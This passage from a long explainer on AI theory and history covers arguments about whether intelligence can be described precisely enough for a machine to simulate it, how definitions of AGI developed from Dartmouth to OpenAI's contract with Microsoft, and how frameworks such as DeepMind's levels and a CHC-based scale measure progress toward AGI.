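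But the conjecture does not require anyone to predict what a particular person will do. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day six months ahead, yet a computer model can produce storms and dry spells much like real ones. Similarly, a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict how any particular human conversation would go. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that reproducing a kind of behaviour is as hard as predicting an instance of it, and human complexity does not show that.

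### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the mathematician Roger Penrose, tried to refute the second premise with Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. Let F be a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can apply, and suppose that F is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G. It follows that F cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that we can see that G is true although F cannot prove it, and that therefore no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. Penrose suggested that human thought may be computation in some sense, but not of a kind that a Turing machine can carry out. The standard reply is that we can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person would have to know that F is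 consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind. Turing had answered the same kind of objection more simply in 1950, by replying that every particular machine has such limits but nobody had proved that people don't.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Turing did not expect programmers to write out a description of intelligence. He guessed that a machine could play the imitation game with about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people could write that much in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, which is one reason he proposed building a machine that learns. He added that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

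Developers now make language models in roughly this way. What they describe precisely is a procedure for learning:

1. Set the model's weights, the numbers that give the strengths of its connections, to random values.
2. Give the model part of a text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word.
3. Calculate the error, −log *p*, as in the scoring of Centaur, where *p* is now the probability of the word that actually came next.
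4. For each weight *w*, work out how a small change would affect the error *L*, and move the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it: *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat with other texts, a very large number of times.

If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. A small adjustment that raises the probability to 0.26 lowers the error to 1.35. The five steps include nothing about grammar, arithmetic or jokes, but after enough repetitions the model can deal with all three. This procedure is a form of supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that supervised learning is the central method of modern AI.

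Machine learning can be taken to fulfill the conjecture indirectly. The first feature of intelligence named in the 1955 wording is learning, in the phrase "every aspect of learning". Researchers have described a way of learning precisely enough for a machine to carry it out, and the machine has then acquired many of the other features. Turing had noticed that a learning machine sounds like a contradiction, because its rules have to be fixed but also change. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States.

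This interpretation has two problems. The first, which matters only if "simulate" means copying the process, is that the procedure does not describe how people learn. *The New Associationism* points out that AI systems need vastly more data than any person encounters, that their learning algorithms have no known counterpart in the brain, and that scientists still lack a well-developed theory of human learning. The second problem applies even if only the results matter. The procedure produces nothing without examples, and if developers run it on records of chess games instead of ordinary text, they get a chess player. The ability to make a joke comes largely from millions of jokes that people wrote, and nobody described what makes them funny.

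The alternative view is that machine learning has shown the description to be unnecessary. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, suggested that if neural networks fulfilled their promise, their success might show that people too behave intelligently in the world without having a theory of it. This is a more accurate account of what happened, because researchers did not first find out what it is to understand a sentence and then program a machine to do it.

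Trained networks do not refute the conjecture. McCarthy and colleagues proposed that a precise description of every feature of intelligence is possible, and a machine that manages without one doesn't show otherwise. In one respect, trained networks even support the conjecture. They run on ordinary computers, which only follow exact instructions, so there is a step-by-step procedure for everything a language model can do. Anyone who used to say that no formal procedure could continue a conversation or translate a poem has to withdraw the claim or deny that the model is really doing these things. The success of learning does, however, cast doubt on the idea that people would find such procedures by analysis.

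### Is a list of weights a description?

Training produces a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 70B, the model Binz and colleagues used to make Centaur, has about 70 billion of them, which would take roughly 2,200 years to read aloud at one per second. Together with a short program for combining them, these numbers determine the model's probability for every possible next word. If a description only has to be precise enough for a machine to simulate something, the numbers and the program meet that standard, because anyone who has them and a big enough computer can reproduce the model's behaviour.

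It is less clear what the file describes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) distinguish a problem from the algorithms that solve it. In their example, sorting, the problem is to return the same items in order. One algorithm repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and another takes the items one by one and inserts each in its place. Someone who knew only the first algorithm's code would have an exact description of one way to sort. But they might not realise that it sorts, and they couldn't tell which details were essential to sorting and which were specific to that algorithm.

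A trained network's weights specify one way of, say, summarising an article, but they contain no definition of a good summary. If developers train the same network again from different random starting values, they will get different weights and much the same ability, so the ability can't be identical to either set of weights. Researchers have begun to work out what some parts of trained networks do, but they are a long way from a readable account of a whole model.

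Whether the weights count therefore depends on what the description is for. They are enough to build a machine, which is all the conjecture requires, but not to explain intelligence. McCarthy wanted an explanation, and complained that chess programs had become strong without their designers understanding the mechanisms. The weights also do not show that training will succeed for every feature. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any of a very wide range of functions as closely as desired. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that any feasible amount of training will find them.

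### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that training cannot find the procedures behind human thought. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they do not deny that such procedures exist. They dispute the further belief that engineers can get a machine with human-like abilities by training it on human behaviour, and that this will inevitably happen soon.

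They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has unlimited access to perfect examples. Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something that a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of the string for the situation. Dr. Ingenia draws the pairs at random from a distribution D, meaning a rule that says how likely each pair is. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

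Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score for choosing at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them would be normal for a person, choosing at random scores 1 per cent, and the program only has to do a little better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as the length *n* of the situation grows, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than 1/*n*^*d*.

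Other assumptions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is too hard even under these conditions, it must be too hard in real life.

"Too hard" here means that no tractable method solves the problem. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, while 2^*n* is about 10^30. The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is too hard in this sense.

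The proof uses an artificial puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. This means that a tractable method for the puzzle would yield tractable methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and other problems for which nobody has found one. The argument then goes as follows:

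1. Suppose that some tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to M, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. With high probability this is the right answer, so M would give a tractable method for an NP-hard problem. If there is no such method, M cannot exist.

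The last step assumes that even computers that make random choices cannot solve NP-hard problems tractably. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it, as Guerzhoy notes in the survey of sceptical arguments.

Van Rooij and colleagues draw very strong conclusions from the theorem. They call any AI system of the near future a "decoy" and say it must go wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it looks. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because engineers who could tractably build and combine the pieces would have solved the intractable problem.

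### What the theorem proves

The second step of the proof has a problem, which Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*: D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. A Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle need not involve human behaviour, so a method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on it. The proof works only if M must succeed "regardless of the distribution", a phrase from the original paper's appendix. It then shows that no tractable method can learn everything that is learnable in principle, and computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

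Guerzhoy illustrates this by applying the proof to image recognition. The mathematics contains nothing specific to people, so one can replace human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image recognition systems. The same reasoning would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. It would even show that a machine cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

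This also undermines the claim that the real task must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's. Perfect data and a free choice of method make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but requiring the method to work for every distribution makes it harder, possibly much harder. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable in practice because puzzles of its general type are NP-hard. Some puzzles of that type have a special structure that makes them easy.

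Human behaviour is very structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. No inductive bias helps with every possible problem, but Dr. Ingenia needs one that helps with learning human behaviour.

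Guerzhoy also considers a defence that van Rooij and the paper both suggest, that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction excludes too little, because such a distribution can still consist of the output of a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. Turing's program with the sixteen-digit numbers was a small example of behaviour that is easy to produce but very hard to learn by watching. To repair the proof, somebody would have to show that human behaviour contains something similar.

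Perhaps it does, since a person with enough patience could carry out Turing's program by hand. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pencil and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way. If the data leave those notes out, the task may be unfair. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encodes with a secret random key, but that failure would be little evidence about whether a machine can be like a person. Guerzhoy also suggests that computer code may already exist for most of the procedures people do carry out, and the machine's examples could include that code. These answers do not settle the matter, but they show that the defence needs a further proof that nobody has supplied.

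The blogger Gyges makes a similar objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate their argument with a figure of about 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges replies that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible method would consider, just as a phone's autocorrect does not try every possible string of letters. Gyges treats the figure as the core of the argument, but the proof does not depend on it. The autocorrect example still counts against the claim that real systems fail even the theorem's very low standard. Language models choose the next word of an unfamiliar human text from tens of thousands of candidates, and they are right far more often than they would be by chance. A result about what happens as *n* grows without limit cannot rule this out for texts of the length that people write.

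Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In the survey from the same year, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, yet physical processes on Earth produced them, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened or the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is wrong. This argument is less convincing than the objection to the proof. Tractability concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it implies little about an event that happened once. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so it could have succeeded even if Dr. Ingenia's method must fail.

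Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. No one has ruled out mathematically that some part of human behaviour is impossible to learn from examples in any reasonable time. A proof either way would need an exact definition of "human-like", and nobody has one. Guerzhoy therefore predicts that if a machine with human-level language ever appears, people will see it working before anyone proves it possible.

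## How did the Dartmouth aim turn into claims of general intelligence?

The Dartmouth proposal listed separate problems, and progress on any one of them would have counted as a success. Companies that now pursue AGI mostly want a single system that does at least as well as people at most kinds of work. Herbert Simon, who had visited the workshop with Allen Newell, was already predicting something close to this in 1957.

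### Early forecasts

Simon gave a talk to operations researchers that November, which he and Newell published in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. *Heuristic Problem Solving* made four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would compose music that critics found valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. The first three are separate feats, much like the items on the Dartmouth list. No computer won a match against the reigning world chess champion until 1997, thirty years later than forecast.

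In the same talk, Simon made a much broader prediction, with no date, that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This makes people the measure of how much machines should be able to do, but leaves open whether one machine or many would cover the range.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He meant that this would be technically possible, not that machines would take every job. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Even if a machine is better than a person at two jobs, it may be more profitable to use it only in the one where its lead is greatest. The technical forecast was far too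 optimistic, since in 1985 no machine could do most of the work in an ordinary office.

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published the boldest forecast of the period, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. This is very close to a modern description of AGI, in which one machine has many unrelated abilities and the threshold is an average person. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so he may not have made this forecast. A safer source is his book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially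 solved within a generation. That is still optimistic, but it allows decades rather than years.

### General intelligent action

Newell and Simon turned the broad prediction into a theory in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can refer to something outside the machine, another expression, or a process the machine can carry out. A computer running the General Problem Solver is a physical symbol system because it stores a formula as an expression and applies rules that turn it into another.

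Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". It makes two claims:

- **Necessity.** Anything that shows general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.
- **Sufficiency.** Any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further so that it shows general intelligence.

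Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". In any real situation, the system must be able to act in a way that suits its ends and meets the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

The sufficiency claim goes further than the Dartmouth conjecture. The conjecture allows a different machine to simulate each feature of intelligence (∀F ∃M), whereas Newell and Simon were writing about one system that can cope with any real situation (∃M ∀S, where S is a situation). They did not require this system to be as good as a person. Depending on how slow the system is allowed to be, a machine that took a year to do what a person does in a minute might have the scope of human action and still be far from human-level.

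McCarthy and colleagues treated their conjecture as a working assumption, whereas Newell and Simon offered their hypothesis as an empirical one, like the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and said that evidence could refute it. Trained neural networks now cast doubt on the necessity claim, because nobody can say what most of the individual numbers in a network refer to. A defender can reply that the numbers are symbols anyway, since the network runs on a digital computer, but this reduces the hypothesis to little more than the claim that a digital computer can be intelligent.

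### The retreat

By 1976 few British research funders still wanted to hear about general intelligence. The mathematician James Lighthill had reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973). He divided it into three parts. The first, advanced automation, built machines for practical purposes, and the second used computers to study the central nervous system. The third, mostly the building of robots, was meant to connect the other two. Lighthill thought the first two had worthwhile aims of their own, but he found so little in the third that he doubted whether artificial intelligence was a single subject. In a televised debate that year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, while McCarthy and two other researchers opposed him.

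Lighthill's main technical criticism was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *b* options at each step and needs *d* steps to reach a solution, it may have to try as many as *b*^*d* sequences. With ten options, three steps give a thousand sequences and twelve steps give a trillion. A method that solves a small puzzle can therefore be useless on a larger problem of the same kind. He argued that programs avoided this only when programmers gave them knowledge about a particular subject, and that this knowledge did not help with other subjects.

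McCarthy replied in his 1974 review, where he called for studying problem-solving independently of how people and animals do it. He thought Lighthill's three categories left that study out. He also pointed out that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports this, since it included measuring the efficiency of a calculation as its fourth problem because trying every answer takes too long. But the field had not solved the problem eighteen years later, and British support for it fell sharply after Lighthill's report.

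Many researchers then came to treat specialized knowledge as a strength. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists in one field. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, had several hundred rules about bacterial infections. One rule identified an organism as *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6, from its reaction to a stain, its rod shape and its ability to grow without oxygen. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had outside specialists rate treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

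MYCIN had matched human experts without having any general intelligence. McCarthy showed how narrow it was in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). Given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. McCarthy granted that a doctor using the program would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, but MYCIN itself had no representation of the fact that patients can die.

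John McCarthy made his fullest complaint about AI programs' lack of generality in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He had chosen the same title for his 1971 Turing Award lecture, but had been unable to write up his thoughts to his satisfaction. He wrote that the problem had been obvious since 1958. One symptom was that a small addition to what a program was meant to do often forced programmers to rewrite it completely, beginning with how it stored its data. Another was that nobody knew how to build a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

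Part of the difficulty is that common sense allows people to take back conclusions. In ordinary logic, a conclusion survives any addition to the premises:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ.

Here Γ is a set of premises, φ is a conclusion that follows from them, and ψ is a further premise. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will reasonably conclude that Tweety can fly, then drop that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy wanted a formal logic that allows this. It would let a programmer store "birds can fly" once, without listing every exception, and use it in many programs.

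McCarthy used "generality" to mean that knowledge put into a machine for one purpose should be available for another. This definition does not compare machines with people. A machine could be very general in this sense and still have less knowledge than a child. MYCIN had almost no generality, even though it outperformed the specialists.

### The employment test

The comparison with people's work returned in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) by Nils Nilsson, an American computer scientist who had helped to build Shakey. Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. He proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test", which measures progress as

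number of jobs that machines can do acceptably ÷ number of jobs that people ordinarily do.

Measuring the fraction of jobs a machine can do has a clear advantage over Simon's forecast, because it gives partial results. A machine that can do a tenth of the jobs scores 0.1, and researchers can track the score over time. But the score depends on how the list divides up jobs. If one list has a single entry for clerks and another has twenty, a program that does clerical work will score very differently on the two.

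The test does not require general intelligence, because thousands of machines that each do one job could also bring the fraction to 1. Nilsson instead recommended building a single kind of general system with extensive built-in abilities, which people could then teach to do any of the jobs, much as an employer trains a new recruit.

### Where the term came from

Nilsson wrote of "human-level" AI, but others had already begun to use the term "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

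In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. He co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, so this part of the history is his own account. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book, which appeared in 2007. Burnell and colleagues quote its definition of an AGI system as one that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created.

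Gubrud's definition requires a machine to do what a human intelligence does, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin's does not mention people. This is the difference that matters most for the breadth standard. A machine that learned several unfamiliar trades badly might satisfy Goertzel and Pennachin's definition but could not satisfy Gubrud's. Anyone who uses "AGI" to mean "as good as a person" is using Gubrud's meaning, though the term is the title of Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

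### A definition by economic value

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, gave the best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company first published the charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

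Nearly every part of the phrase needs further definition. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", but "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages earned. Suppose office work accounted for 40 per cent of all hours and 60 per cent of all wages. A machine that outperformed people only at office work would then be AGI by wages but not by hours. The phrase also leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, however much intelligence it takes.

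Money depended on how AGI was defined. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of the deal (2019) said the company would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. It described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract set a different standard. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is the charter's with "systems" changed to "a highly autonomous system". A machine that did ordinary jobs slightly better than ordinary workers could meet this definition without being a world expert in anything.

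Under the charter's plural wording, a collection of specialised programs could perhaps count as AGI, but the contract's singular wording appears to require one system.

CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a statement by OpenAI that its board would decide whether a system had reached the threshold for AGI, and that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licences. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration that its own board would make. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon, according to Fortune (2025).

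An agreement from 2023 reportedly added a financial threshold. Willison quotes a December 2024 news report based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but the two are barely related. A narrow product that everybody needs might earn $100 billion, and a machine with every human ability would earn nothing if its owners gave it away. Someone would also still have to judge whether the threshold had been met, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, not to have earned them already.

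OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025. If the company declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The two companies also reduced what depended on the outcome, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI. In February 2026 a joint statement on the website of OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment:

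| Microsoft's entitlement | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

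The April announcement does not contain the term "AGI". Under its terms, the payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this wording that the clause was no longer in force. That is a good inference, because every duration in the announcement has a calendar date.

OpenAI kept AGI as its goal. The day before the amendment, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeated that the company's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but left out the charter's definition of AGI. The Decoder reported that he had called AGI "not a super useful term" the previous August, when large payments still depended on it. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's president and the heads of Nvidia announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. By then, the revenue share no longer depended on whether they were right.

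### How much of this is Dartmouth's?

The proposal's four aims (using language, forming abstractions, solving problems reserved for people, and self-improvement) all remain part of the pursuit of AGI. A machine could hardly do most paid work without language and abstraction, and Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement that a system learn to solve new problems is a modest form of self-improvement. The range of problems reserved for people has shrunk so much that Dartmouth marked the seventieth anniversary in October 2026 with a conference, *What Must Remain Human?*, on where AI should never replace human judgement.

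The proposal did not require a single system, set a human threshold or mention economic value. In 1957 Simon compared machines with the range of problems humans handle, and by 1965 he was comparing them with the work humans do. He and Newell described a single general system in 1976. OpenAI's charter later made economic value part of the definition of artificial general intelligence. Most of these additions were made early by people who had been at Dartmouth, so it is easy to mistake them for part of the proposal. McCarthy may have done so when he recalled hoping for "human-level AI".

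The AGI goal descends from the Dartmouth project, but reaching it would not confirm the Dartmouth conjecture. "Most economically valuable work" leaves out many features of intelligence, and a trained system may do the work without anyone having described how. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived needs evidence about a particular system, which the conjecture does not provide, and has to say which people the system matches at which tasks.

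## How can one measure whether a machine matches people across many fields?

Showing that a machine matches people across many fields requires choosing the tasks, the people to compare it with, how to combine the scores, and what help the machine may use. Each choice can change the answer even if the machine stays the same. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify most of these choices.

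How a machine measures up depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose one adult in a hundred can program, and a machine programs as well as the median programmer. It is then average among programmers but better than 99.5 per cent of all adults, because it outperforms half of the programmers and everyone who cannot program. The choice of tasks matters just as much. A machine that learned from text would do better on a list of written examinations than on one that includes cooking and childcare.

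The method of combining scores matters most when a machine performs unevenly across tests. If it does very well on nine tests and fails the tenth completely, an average will hardly show the failure, but a rule that requires a pass on every test will give it no credit for the other nine. Scores also depend on the help a machine receives, which includes calculators, internet access and the harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments.

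### A grid of levels

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made an early attempt to set out these choices. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, noted that the usual descriptions of AGI leave open "what tasks?" and "which people?". They proposed a grid with performance down the side and generality, either narrow or general, across the top:

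| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
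| 5. Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The last column is now out of date, but the thresholds are still used. Morris and colleagues thought that most existing definitions of AGI fit level 2, but that the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes machines that outperform people at most valuable work, fits level 4 better.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being tested. A machine's written English, for example, is compared with that of literate and fluent people. This makes level 2 harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison group changes from task to task. A machine would have to equal the median translator at translating, the median accountant at accounts and the median programmer at programming. No single person can do that for most skills, so a Competent AGI would be much more versatile than any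 human being.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They variously described that share as "most" tasks, as a majority, and as probably very high but below 100 per cent. A machine that passed 60 tasks out of 100 would meet the first two descriptions but not the third. They also left open whether the people being compared with the machine may use tools. They argued that a driver without any modern safety aids is not the most informative comparison for deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough.

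The grid also has five levels of performance but no levels of generality between narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel graded generality as well.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tasks are based on a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

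Psychologists arrived at this theory by giving many different tests to many people and working out which scores rise and fall together. The method is factor analysis. In the simplest case, a single underlying ability influences test *i* with strength λ_i and test *k* with strength λ_k, and nothing else connects the two. The correlation between the scores is then

r_ik = λ_i λ_k.

If a vocabulary test depends on an ability with strength 0.8 and a reading test depends on the same ability with strength 0.7, the correlation between the tests is the product, 0.56. Psychologists use thousands of such correlations to infer the abilities that would explain them. The CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering arbitrary pairs of things. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing.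 The top layer is a general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of ten points. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
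| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
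| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This profile is uneven, with full marks in some abilities and none in another. Most of the tasks are easy for people, and the framework deliberately excludes specialist and physical skills.

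The definition is a list of specifications rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and publish their own estimate. That keeps the standard from going out of date, but two graders may disagree. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we can't tell from the published totals how current models would score.

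Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the total of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. This total is not a measured human result either. A well-educated adult who had forgotten calculus and could not keep a musical beat would score below 100 and, under a literal reading of the test, fall short of AGI.

### What one row of scores can prove

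GPT-5's row is 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6, 3. Whether it describes a machine more than halfway to human-level or one with no general intelligence at all depends on how one combines the ten numbers. Adding them gives 57 out of 100. Counting the abilities with at least half marks gives five out of ten, which is not a majority. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

G = (9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0.

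One zero makes the whole product zero. The last column below shows what would happen if GPT-5 gained three points for long-term memory storage and nothing else changed:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 0% | 30% |
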